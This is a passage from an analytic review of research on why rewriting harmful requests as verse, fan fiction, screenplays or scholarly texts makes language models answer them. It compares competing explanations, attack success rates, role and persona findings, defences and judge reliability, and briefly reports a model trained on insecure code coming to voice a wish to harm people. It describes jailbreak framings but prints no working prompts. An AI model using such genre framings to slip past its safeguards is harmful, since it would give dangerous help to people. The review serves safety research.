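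These effects are very large, but they may not come from vocabulary alone, because many of the rewrites also moved the request into a game or a fictional world, which changes the framing and sometimes the genre. The genre-shift hypothesis could therefore explain part of the increase. Separating the effect of vocabulary from those of framing and genre would require rewrites that remain plain chat messages about the real world.

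Over-refusal gives some independent support to the view that models react to words. Such a model would refuse a harmless question that sounds bad and answer a harmful one that sounds fine. The genre-shift hypothesis doesn't explain over-refusal, since both questions can be ordinary chat messages.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SpecCloak* that removing risk words from requests for malicious code only partly lowered refusals, while specification-style text cut them to below 9% in all five models, even when the risk words remained. These results count against the simplest form of the genre-shifting explanation, in which refusal depends on vocabulary alone. They are compatible with a broader form, because a model could read every risk word and still take the request as harmless, just as a reader of a crime novel is not alarmed by the word "murder".

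Testing the broader form means looking at the model's internal states, and researchers disagree about what those states show. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites some studies that found jailbreaks work by weakening the internal signal of harm, and another that found the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

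The unnoticed-harm explanation is similar to the coverage version. Golchin and Wetter suspect that the companies' own safety training relies on the same cues as the public test sets. If they are right, safety training lacks examples of calmly worded harmful requests. In the coverage version, the missing examples share a genre instead. A developer could compare the two explanations by adding calmly worded harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the safety data, all of them as plain chat messages. The model should then get better at refusing harmful poems too if unnoticed harm is the main problem, but the poems should still get past its refusals if the gap is one of genre.

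The two explanations could also work together, because a genre usually has its own style of language, such as the technical terms of a journal article or the imagery of verse. Genre would then weaken refusal indirectly, by changing the language of the request, and the same language in a chat message should have nearly the same effect.

### Who seems to be speaking

A chat model receives everything as one stream of text. Tags divide the stream into roles, which include the developer's standing instructions (the "system" role), the user's messages, the model's reasoning, its answers, and material from outside tools, such as web pages. The tags are meant to determine how the model treats each part. For example, it should follow a user's instructions but treat a web page only as information.

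Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated whether models actually rely on the tags. They took passages of ordinary web text and put each one inside all five kinds of tag. They then trained what they call role probes on the model's internal states. Because the words were the same every time, the probes could learn only what difference the tags made.

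The researchers first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, and gave the user's messages 3%. When the researchers removed every tag, the figure for the reasoning was 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85% again, and the probe gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text. The model's internal states reflected how the text sounded and were largely unaffected by its tags.

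The result also held in 200 real conversations in which the researchers relabelled users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the messages still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never more than 20% as tool output. Text also scored lower as system text the later it came in the prompt, and inserting the proper tags made no difference. This decline may be why long system prompts become somewhat less effective.

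These findings suggest a rival to the genre explanation. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful user requests. If a data sheet or a journal article doesn't sound like a user's request, the model may give less weight to the harm, even though the text is in the user's turn. Ye and colleagues do not make this argument about genres. Their theory concerns text that gains authority by passing for a more trusted source. Their probes also covered only five roles, which did not include a narrator or a poet.

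The extension is easy to test, though. A researcher could write the same harmful requests in several genres and measure how strongly each one registers as user text. If apparent source is what matters, that score should predict refusal within each genre, and a poem that clearly registers as user text should be treated the same as prose. If the genre-shift hypothesis is right, poems will still get past refusals more often than prose with the same score.

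Ye and colleagues also connect roles with conflicting goals, proposing that separate roles exist to keep competing objectives apart. For example, reasoning needs to be exploratory and can be messy, while an answer should be clear and concise, and it is hard to train one kind of text to be both. When a model confuses the roles, the objectives mix again. If they are right, role confusion would be one cause of conflicting goals, so evidence for one explanation would not count against the other.

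### Which character the model is playing

The other part of the role view concerns who is speaking in the reply. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe a persona selection model, in which a language model learns to imitate many different characters during pretraining. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users of a chatbot mainly deal with that character. Each training example is therefore evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

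The role explanation accounts for some otherwise puzzling results. Training a model to slip security flaws into code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, presumably because someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. This broader change disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, since a character who supplies it on request is merely following instructions. The explanation also suggests that a jailbreak prompt can make some other character more likely than the Assistant, and that this character may not object to helping with a harmful request.

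Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to locate the Assistant among the characters a model can play. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, a model answered 240 questions under five instructions to play the part. The researchers averaged the model's internal states over the answers that fitted each role, and did the same for the model's normal answers. They called the direction from the average of all the roles to the average of the normal answers the Assistant Axis.

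Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie towards the Assistant's end of the main line of variation between roles, and bards, ghosts and tricksters lie towards the other. The pattern was very similar in all three models. It probably predates assistant training, because models that had only been pretrained described themselves more often as having supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, when pushed towards the Assistant's end.

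Lu and colleagues then tried 1,100 prompts that each paired a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. These produced harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Moving the models' internal states towards the Assistant's end made harmful answers much less common. Often the model steered its answer towards something harmless instead of refusing outright.

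Constant steering of this kind can damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers also developed a milder method called activation capping, which sets a floor:

new state = old state − axis × min(position on the axis − floor, 0)

For example, suppose the floor is 5 and the model's position is 3. The last term is then −2, and subtracting it raises the position to 5. At a position of 7, the term is 0 and nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

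This is good causal evidence that leaving the Assistant character contributes to some jailbreaks. It also shows that a jailbreak doesn't require a change of genre, because an instruction to play a part followed by a direct question is still an ordinary chat. But the prompts asked for characters who were likely to comply, such as a violent extremist, so it isn't surprising that they had some effect. More than 40% of the harmful answers also remained after the capping.

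Distance from the Assistant is also a rather weak guide to harm. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question. The model's position on the axis in the first exchange had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Harm depends partly on which character replaces the Assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

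Some findings hint at a connection between persona and verse. "Poet" was among the five roles least like the Assistant in both Gemma and Qwen, and requests to write in a particular author's voice tended to move models away from the Assistant. The models stayed within the Assistant's usual range during long conversations in which they helped users with drafts. If persona is the cause, asking a model to speak as a tormented poet should be riskier than asking it to correct a poem's metre, even when both prompts contain the same harmful verse, whereas the two requests should be about equally risky if the cause is genre.

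Personas and genres often change together. A journal article implies a scientist as its author, and a screenplay supplies named speakers. A change of genre may work by evoking a typical speaker, in which case the genre and persona accounts are both correct. To separate them, a researcher could keep the genre fixed and vary the character, such as by giving the same line in a screenplay to a cautious pharmacist or a reckless one. The researcher could also vary the genre with little change in persona by using genres without an obvious speaker, such as the data sheet.

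Marks and colleagues are unsure how much personas explain. Automated searches have found near-gibberish strings that make models comply, and such strings seem unlikely to imply a more obliging character. The researchers suggest that the strings exploit something like a software bug, which distorts the model's portrayal of the Assistant. They also consider the possibility that a model simulates a whole story with the Assistant as one of its characters, so that the plot affects what the Assistant does. This is close to the genre-shift hypothesis, because the cause would be the kind of story rather than a character's personality.

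One observation by Marks and colleagues is hard to explain under either version of that hypothesis. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, without chat formatting. Such a list would normally continue with the next instruction, but the model always changed the subject. Marks and colleagues say that essentially all training after pretraining takes the form of dialogues with a user, so a gap in the training's coverage should also have led the model to continue the list. One possible explanation they suggest is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. However, biological weapons are among the most extreme harms, and a developer may have trained the model far more heavily against helping with them than against helping with fraud or burglary.

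### Different routes for different jailbreaks

Perhaps no single explanation covers all jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, and found that a single attack could exploit both. Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers should explain each successful jailbreak separately, because a method that works for one type of harm may fail for another.

Their own technique starts with a plain request that a model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It copies small, interpretable pieces of the model's internal state from the plain request to the jailbreak version, choosing the most influential piece each time, until the model refuses again. In one Llama chat model this took six pieces on average, whereas earlier techniques often failed after 20. So a jailbreak can have a fairly compact explanation, but this doesn't establish that different jailbreaks have different explanations.

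Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, studied 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods. Probes could predict which attempts would succeed when they had been trained on the method, but often did worse than guessing on a method left out of training. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the kind of difference between attacks that the rival views predict. A persona jailbreak left the model's internal harm signal intact but suppressed its refusal signal, an attack that reworded requests suppressed the harm signal, and one that disguised requests as code suppressed both. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) also places the failure in roleplay jailbreaks between recognising harm and refusing.

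If different genres work for different reasons, "genre jailbreak" may be a poor category. Verse might work mainly because its imagery hides the harm, exam papers because they set a task, and screenplays because they supply a character. A screenplay jailbreak would then have more in common with a persona jailbreak in an ordinary chat than with a poem. The genre-shift hypothesis instead implies that poems, screenplays and exam papers exploit the same weakness in the model, so a probe trained on successful poem jailbreaks should work better on screenplays than on persona prompts in a chat.

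Pluralism can accommodate any result, so it explains a jailbreak only if its defenders say beforehand which route the jailbreak will take. Some evidence also suggests that the routes share a weakness. Chua and colleagues found that the signal of harm returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more faintly for the code attack. They then trained models to link recognising harm with refusing, both while reading the prompt and while answering. This single change cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B by more than three quarters.

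Pluralism, the view that different jailbreaks succeed for different reasons, is compatible with the claim that genre shifting explains many jailbreaks, but not with the stronger claim that most successful rewritings have a shift in genre in common.

### Four tests

Four experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first changes a request's genre but keeps its risk words, to see whether the model still answers. The second compares the rewritten request with a plain one of the same length, since rewriting usually lengthens a request and length alone might weaken refusal. The third examines the model's internal states during a successful jailbreak for signs that it still represents the request as harmful. The fourth adds harmful requests in one genre, paired with refusals, to the safety training data and then tests the model on harmful requests in other genres.

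The length test is the least useful for telling the views apart, because nearly all of them predict that the effect will persist. Its main use is to rule out length itself as the cause.

| View | Risk words kept | Length matched | Harm still recognised | Training carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre shift, compliance-norm version | The model still answers | The effect remains | Usually yes | Partly; less to genres that strongly invite an answer |
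| Genre shift, coverage version | The model still answers | The effect remains, unless safety data also lacked long requests | Either; the model may have failed to learn recognition or refusal in that genre | Little, except to very similar genres |
| Conflicting goals | The model still answers if the task is equally pressing | The effect remains if the added text sets no task of its own | Yes | Yes, if the model learns to rank safety above the task |
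| Unnoticed harm | The model refuses again, unless the context still makes the request look harmless | The effect remains if the longer plain request is still obviously harmful | No | Yes, to genres that disguise harm in a similar way |
| Roles and personas | The model still answers if the apparent speaker or character is the same | The effect remains | Usually yes | Yes, if training strengthens the Assistant character generally |
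| Pluralism | Depends on the jailbreak | Depends on the jailbreak | Yes for some jailbreaks, no for others | Only between jailbreaks that work by the same route |

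## Evidence from fiction and verse

A researcher can test whether genre matters by making the same harmful request in two genres and comparing how often a model answers. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, for which Icaro Lab tested 25 models from nine companies. Its 20 hand-written poems had an average attack success rate of 62%, but Icaro Lab does not report how often the models answered the same requests in prose. A second experiment in the study includes a prose comparison, so it is better evidence about genre.

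### The same requests in prose and verse

The second experiment used 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark. The requests cover 12 types of harm, from defamation to weapons of mass destruction. The language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each request as a poem, and each tested model received both versions once, with no follow-up. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 8.08% of the prose requests and 43.07% of the poems.

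| Company | Unsafe in prose | Unsafe in verse | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | +62 | 23 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | +57 | 20 |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | +56 | 24 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | +49 | 9 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | +46 | 17 |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | +38 | 10 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | +23 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | +7 | 5 |
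| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | +3 | 3 |

The odds in the last column are the chance of an unsafe answer divided by the chance of a safe one, calculated from the two rates. They are useful because percentage points understate the effect of verse on models that seldom fail. OpenAI's models started with a very low rate of unsafe answers, and verse raised it by only 7 points, but their odds of an unsafe answer rose fivefold. That is a slightly larger increase in odds than for xAI's models, whose rate rose by 23 points.

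The study's tables are more reliable than its text. Icaro Lab writes that verse bypassed safety mechanisms in every model it evaluated, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was safer when requests were in verse. Its rate of unsafe responses fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from about 27 requests to 7. The text also gives a range of 45–55% for the Claude models on the hand-written poems, but the table lists 10%, 35% and 45%. The text gives the largest increase as threefold in one place and 18-fold in another. The higher figure is about right for Qwen3-Max alone, while the average rate rose about fivefold.

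The differences between companies support the coverage version of the genre-shift hypothesis. The companies' pretraining data presumably contains much the same poetry, so if models answered harmful poems because of how poems normally continue, we would expect the effect to be more even across companies. Safety training probably differs more, though this is a guess. Even if it does, a resistant model may have learned to recognise harmful aims in any form without seeing a harmful poem in training.

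A model's ability to understand poetry may also matter. Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the poems, the middle one to 3.7% and the largest to 6.1%. Icaro Lab suggests that small models may fail to understand figurative requests, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64 in *Jailbroken*. Google's three models do not show this pattern, as their rates were all between 65% and 67%.

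The increase varied less by type of harm than by the company that made the model. The rate rose in all 12 categories, by amounts ranging from 25 points for sexual content to 45 for privacy. One would expect this if the cause were something about verse rather than a gap in safety training on one subject.

The hand-written poems drew unsafe answers much more often than the machine-written ones from some of the more resistant models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 45% of the hand-written poems and 10% of the machine-written ones, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 50% and 9%. Human skill may explain this, but the topics also differed, since 14 of the 20 hand-written poems concerned cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Icaro Lab calls them its "top 20" poems, which suggests that it picked them from a larger set, perhaps because they worked. The sample is also small, so Claude Sonnet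 4.5's rate of 45%, or nine poems, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 66%.

### What else changes when prose becomes verse

Icaro Lab tried to hold the intent of each request fixed by checking that every poem stayed in the same category of harm as the original, and discarded fewer than 1% of them. This check is fairly loose, because a poem about fraud can still be a milder request than the prose version. If that happened often, some of the "unsafe" answers were replies to these milder requests.

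Differences in length and vocabulary are bigger problems for the comparison between poems and prose. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* with Qwen3-14B, an open model outside the original 25. The model gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of the prose requests and 46.92% of the poems. But the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and many lacked the alarming words of the originals. In a small ablation of poetic devices, the researchers traced some of the apparent effect of rhyme to those missing words. The explanation that models fail to notice the harm would therefore also predict the rise in unsafe answers.

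This second result is not an independent replication, since the two teams overlap and both used DeepSeek-R1 to write the poems. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, had complained that the original study had not been independently replicated. Queiroz also objects that Icaro Lab withheld the poems, which makes the results hard to check, and that it treated "poetry" as one thing without controlling for metre, rhyme or the complexity of the language. The models might therefore have reacted to unusual writing in general. Queiroz proposes comparing the poems with experimental prose, which departs from ordinary prose without being verse. If the experimental prose worked as well as the poems, the effect would have little to do with verse as a genre.

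The closest thing to an independent retest comes from the fan-fiction study by Luo and colleagues, which included a verse attack for comparison. The attack succeeded 35% of the time on average across eight models, only one of which Icaro Lab had also tested. On that model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it worked 15–20% of the time, far below the 67% that Icaro Lab found with machine-written poems. The two studies used different requests, poems and judges, and Luo and colleagues' Gemini figures probably rest on a few dozen requests, since they come in steps of 5 or 10 points. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the success rate of a verse attack depends heavily on who or what writes the verse.

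### Twelve kinds of fan fiction

Luo and colleagues tested whether the weakness extends beyond one style. They used twelve subgenres from Archive of Our Own, a very large fan-fiction site, including screenplays, letters and diaries, slow romances, and stories set in coffee shops. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, turned each of 290 harmful behaviours into a request for a short scene in each subgenre. Across eight models, these requests succeeded 73.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for six existing attacks on the same behaviours.

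The second figure is the success rate of other jailbreaks, most of which are themselves fiction or verse. The study does not give a rate for plain requests, so the comparison can show that some creative requests work much better than others, but not how much better a request works when it is written as fiction instead of stated plainly.

Length could explain part of the difference, so Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini rewrite the six comparison attacks to match the length of the fan-fiction requests. The table gives average success rates on the larger of their two sets of behaviours.

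| Kind of request | Original length | Matched length |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona | 14% | 8% |
| Escalating conversation, condensed into one message | 17% | 31% |
| Story within a story | 26% | 31% |
| Story with a happy ending | 26% | 25% |
| Verse | 36% | 46% |
| Vivid narrative | 36% | 66% |
| Fan fiction, average of twelve subgenres | 74% | – |

Luo and colleagues conclude that writing style matters independently of length, because fan fiction still beats the comparison attacks by a factor of about two. That is fair for most rows, but the vivid narrative almost matched fan fiction after GPT-5.4-mini lengthened it, and equalled it on the smaller set of behaviours, at 72%. The advantage of fan fiction may therefore come partly from having a capable model write a detailed request for a story, whatever the subgenre.

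Their statistical model gives similar results. At the same length, a fan-fiction request had about six times the odds of success of a comparison attack. Doubling the length of a request roughly doubled its odds. In two of the eight models, the estimate for length was larger than the one for fan fiction, but the estimates are in different units and hard to compare. Among fan-fiction requests of 650 to 1,000 characters, length made no clear difference to success.

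In another experiment, Luo and colleagues combined fan fiction with each of the older attacks. Fan fiction alone succeeded 77% of the time. Adding the vivid narrative raised this to 83%, but adding verse lowered it to 60%. If safety training simply became less effective as requests moved further from ordinary chat, adding verse should have raised the success rate. The drop fits the compliance-norm version somewhat better, since verse seldom gives instructions, although GPT-5.4-mini may write less effective requests when it has to meet two sets of requirements.

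The effect of fan fiction varied a lot between models. On Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, fan-fiction attacks succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 15% for older attacks. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro the figures were 57% and 53%, and the 95% interval for their ratio runs from 0.89 to 1.29, so there may be no difference. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek's model resists fiction, because the older attacks already worked more than half the time, which left less room for improvement. The model also returned many empty replies to fan-fiction requests, which Luo and colleagues counted as failed attacks and suspect came from an input filter. Its other replies to these requests were often unsafe.

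More seriously, conflicting goals would explain these results just as well as genre shifting does, because asking for a scene changes the genre of the answer and also gives the model a legitimate creative task. Because all twelve subgenres are fiction, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a particular genre from that of a fictional setting. The subgenres also differ more in vocabulary than in form. When Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the subgenre of a request, it was right 99% of the time using short strings of letters, but only 39% of the time using features such as sentence length and punctuation. In this report's terms, much of what they varied was register and subject matter.

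### Stories compared with plain requests

Ntais (2025), in *Jailbreak Mimicry*, supplies the missing comparison. On 200 harmful requests, the open model gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the plain versions and 81% of versions rewritten as screenplays, novel excerpts, game designs and similar texts. The same rewrites succeeded 79.5% of the time on Llama 3, 66.5% on GPT-4 and 33% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The Llama figure includes harmful answers that a separate filter removed afterwards.)

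This gap is far larger than the one for verse, but a special-purpose model wrote these texts after training on 529 rewrites, most of which had already worked on gpt-oss-20b. When an ordinary small model wrote them without that training, only 12% succeeded. Changing the setting therefore raised the rate from 1.5% to 12%, and learning from past successes accounted for the rest of the increase. The ordinary model may have been a poor writer, but the full 80 points still shouldn't be credited to narrative. Length changed here too, from an average of 23 tokens to 127.

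Bisconti and colleagues tested 40 hand-written cyberpunk tales on 26 models and found a success rate of 71.3%, even higher than that of Icaro Lab's poems. They had predicted that the tales would succeed more often than equivalent direct requests and ordinary fictional prose, but they report no rates for either. The tales also came with a literary analysis task, so their success is a weak test of genre shifting.

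These experiments leave little doubt that putting a harmful request into verse or fiction makes many models more likely to answer it. They are much weaker evidence that genre is the reason. The poetry study has a prose baseline but does not control for length or vocabulary, while the fan-fiction study controls for length but has no baseline of plain requests.

### A reminder to be safe

Luo and colleagues also tested two defences. One adds a short safety reminder to the model's standing instructions. The other makes ten copies of each request, changes some characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote among the results.

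| Defence | Fan fiction | Comparison attacks | Gap in points | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 28% | 45 | 3.1 |
| Safety reminder | 34% | 8% | 26 | 6.3 |
| Altered copies | 48% | 13% | 35 | 6.8 |

Luo and colleagues stress the last column, which averages each model's own ratio, and argue that such defences mostly stop familiar attacks and would lead attackers to use fan fiction. The ratio doubled, but the gap in percentage points shrank, because the reminder stopped 39 fan-fiction attacks per hundred attempts, against 20 comparison attacks. Both defences are worth having, although a third of the fan-fiction requests still got past the better one.

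The reminder made the models refuse more than half of the fan-fiction requests that they would otherwise have answered, without teaching them anything about fiction. This suggests that the models could often detect harm in a request, but that detecting it had too little effect on their responses. That would fit the conflicting-goals explanation and some forms of the coverage version. Alternatively, the reminder may have made the models check more carefully for harm that they had missed.

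### How far to trust the judges

Both main studies used models as judges, and in each study one judge had also written the requests. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the poems and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the fan-fiction requests. All three judges in the poetry study were also among the 25 models tested. A judge that wrote a poem might read it too generously and see a harmful meaning that the answer doesn't contain. It could not decide the result alone, because an answer counted as unsafe only if two of the three judges agreed, or two of four in the fan-fiction study.

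Suppose that verse had no real effect and the true rate of unsafe answers stayed at 8.08%. To produce the measured 43.07%, the judges would have had to flag a share *f* of the safe answers by mistake:

8.08% + (91.92% × *f*) = 43.07%, so *f* is about 38%

Errors on that scale should have shown up in the human check, in which five people gave 2,100 labels to 600 answers and, according to Icaro Lab, agreed strongly with the judges. The definition of "unsafe" is a more serious concern, because it includes any compliant engagement with a harmful request, even if the answer contains no useful information. Discussing a poem in general terms did not count, though, since Icaro Lab gives such an answer as an example of a safe one. Icaro Lab says that judge models tend to overstate harm, yet concludes that its own rates are probably too low because its labelling was conservative. That conclusion is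 hard to accept when the definition is this broad.

Other research gives reasons to worry about errors in both directions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with people's labels for 6,642 answers and found that the judges did little better than chance. Averaging several judges did not solve the problem, and they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. The judges would do better on a full set of answers, because people labelled only those that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge can label correctly. The result still matters for measured success rates, because they count only flagged answers. By the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, about 22%, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped.

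None of those answers came from verse or fan fiction. Some came from attacks that add strings of gibberish or try thousands of variations until a judge accepts one, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. The poems and fan-fiction requests each got one attempt.

In the fan-fiction study, the automatic judges seem to have missed harmful answers more often than they labelled harmless ones as harmful. A member of Luo and colleagues' team labelled 200 answers without seeing the automatic labels, and counted an answer as harmful only if it was usable and addressed the request. Fictional prose without practical detail did not count. Of the 100 answers that the judges had labelled successful, 99 met this standard, as did 48 of the 100 labelled failures. If those shares held for all the fan-fiction answers, the true success rate would be about 85% rather than 73%. This estimate relies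 on one team member's labels. The audit also did not cover the comparison attacks, so it cannot show whether the measured difference in success rate between them and the fan-fiction attack is accurate.

Style may cause judges to overlook harm. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of a model's answers could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect by adding fixed sentences around otherwise unchanged answers. They tested eight judges on 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals. When a brief refusal came before the harmful text, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" labels to "safe", while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4%. A preface about a university course fooled Llama Guard 4, a model built for moderation, 12.3% of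 the time, but OpenAI's moderation model was almost unaffected by anything the researchers tried.

The errors were concentrated in prose. When harmful answers followed the brief refusal, GPT-4o-mini mislabelled 46% of those on disinformation and none of the 17 on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose better than into code. A harmful passage in a story might blend in even better, though they did not test fiction.

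Better instructions make the judge much more accurate. StrongREJECT, a method from 2024, was a response to "jailbreaks" that produced compliant but empty answers. Its rubric scores whether an answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a similar rubric, with instructions to ignore tone and grade only the actionable content, the model's error rate after the brief refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. In the fan-fiction audit, the judge that used StrongREJECT agreed with the human on 81% of answers, compared with 56% for the worst of the other three judges.

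### Whether the answers are any use

A jailbroken model can answer a harmful request incorrectly. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke them. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. A high attack success rate could therefore include many useless answers.

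The loss has since become much smaller in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with multiple-choice science questions, most of them in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Most of these jailbreaks were ciphers, which a model must decode before it can answer the question. With the role-play jailbreaks, every model above Haiku lost less than 10%.

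Verse and fiction need no decoding in that sense, so they probably reduce a strong model's performance only a little. But jailbreaks that added more text reduced performance more, even among those without ciphers, and poems and stories add text. Also, a multiple-choice test measures whether a model can still pick the right answer. A model that could explain a procedure in full may leave most of it out of a scene because the story doesn't need it. The audit of the fan-fiction answers suggests that they often contained usable detail, but the auditor only read them and did not test whether anything would work. Icaro Lab's criteria for judging answers to the poems did not require accuracy.

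### More recent models

Most of the models in these studies are small or from 2025. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three later models from Anthropic on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed techniques, including encoded text, role-play and requests for encyclopedia articles, succeeded 0.17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, in about 47,000 attempts on each. In 2023, requests for a Wikipedia article worked far more often on GPT-4.

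Less rigid changes of framing still worked on some models. Franco had another model rewrite each request once in a persuasive form, such as an appeal to authority or a hypothetical case. This succeeded 3.0% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the most vulnerable, but Franco used a different model to write the attacks on it, which may explain some of the difference.

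These rates are much lower than 43% or 73%, but the standard was also stricter, since an answer counted only if at least four of five judges called it harmful. The most lenient judge would have rejected 20% of the same 6,840 suspicious answers and the strictest 66.5%, so the choice of judges alone can change a success rate severalfold.

Franco did not test verse or fan fiction, though *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) examines how changes of style affect the safety of frontier models. A model's resistance to one kind of text does not reliably predict its resistance to another. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that was safer in verse than in prose, but it gave unsafe answers to about a third of the cyberpunk tales.

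## Academic, teaching and technical-document framings

Models refuse harmful requests less often when researchers present them as theological debates, administrative documents, students' questions or software specifications, just as they do with poems and stories. The genre-shift hypothesis predicts this, but non-fiction genres also tend to introduce two other features that might lead a model to answer.

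One is a task, such as summarising a report or translating a letter. The other is a claim of legitimate purpose, since a journal article implies research and a worksheet implies teaching. Each of these can change without the others, as with the earlier question about candle wax:

| What changes | The request |
|---|---|
| Genre | An entry on wax stains in a textile-care manual |
| Task | A chat message asking for a summary of an article about wax stains |
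| Claimed purpose | A chat message from someone who says they teach textile conservation and asks how to remove wax |

Most experiments with academic and technical framings change at least two of these at once, so a high attack success rate does not show which one mattered.

### Five scholarly rewrites

In April 2026 Icaro Lab, which had run the poetry study, published the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. The lab took harmful requests from AILuminate, as the poetry study had, and used a language model to rewrite them in five forms: a theological debate, an administrative document, a fragmentary text to be interpreted, a stream-of-consciousness memoir and a cyberpunk tale. Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewrites 55%. The memoirs had the lowest rate, 36.8%, and the theological debates the highest, about 65%.

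Anthropic's models were the most resistant, giving unsafe answers to 16.7% of the rewrites. MiniMax's models came next at 29%, OpenAI's and Qwen's were both around 42%, and several companies' models were above 65%. Even Anthropic's rate rose by 14 percentage points, which multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about seven. Across all models, the odds rose about thirtyfold.

The rates were also similar for very different dangers, at 57% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 56% for cyberattacks and 55% for harmful manipulation. Developers presumably train models hardest against helping with weapons. If so, the extra training seems to have added little protection against these rewrites. The coverage version of the genre-shift hypothesis would predict this if most of that training used plain requests.

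Icaro Lab concludes that current models lack "stylistic robustness" and respond to familiar wording rather than to the user's intent. That may be true, but the benchmark changed more than style. Each rewrite also gave the model an analytical task, which Icaro Lab chose so that completing it would produce much the same output as answering the plain question. Icaro Lab says the benchmark exploits both weaknesses described in *Jailbroken*, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The 55% therefore combines the effects of an unfamiliar form, the loss of alarming words and a competing task.

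There is no comparison with the same tasks in plain modern prose, so the effect of the scholarly forms is unknown. The forms would have added very little if the plain requests succeeded about half the time, but would account for almost all of the successes if the plain requests succeeded 4% of the time.

The poetry study is a rough substitute because its machine-written poems came from the same source but included no separate task. They succeeded 43% of the time, more often than the memoirs, which did include one. So a large effect doesn't require a separate task, and adding one doesn't guarantee a larger effect. But the two experiments used different sets of models and judges, so small differences between their rates mean little.

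OpenAI's models gave unsafe answers to 9% of the machine-written poems and about 42% of the scholarly rewrites, while Qwen's gave them to 62% of the poems and about 42% of the rewrites. Changes in the models could explain part of these differences. But if verse and scholarly writing exploited exactly the same weakness, we would expect models that resist the first to resist the second, and OpenAI's did not. Perhaps they had learned to recognize harmful requests in verse but still tended to comply when the request was presented as an analytical task.

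### Repeating what the user supplied

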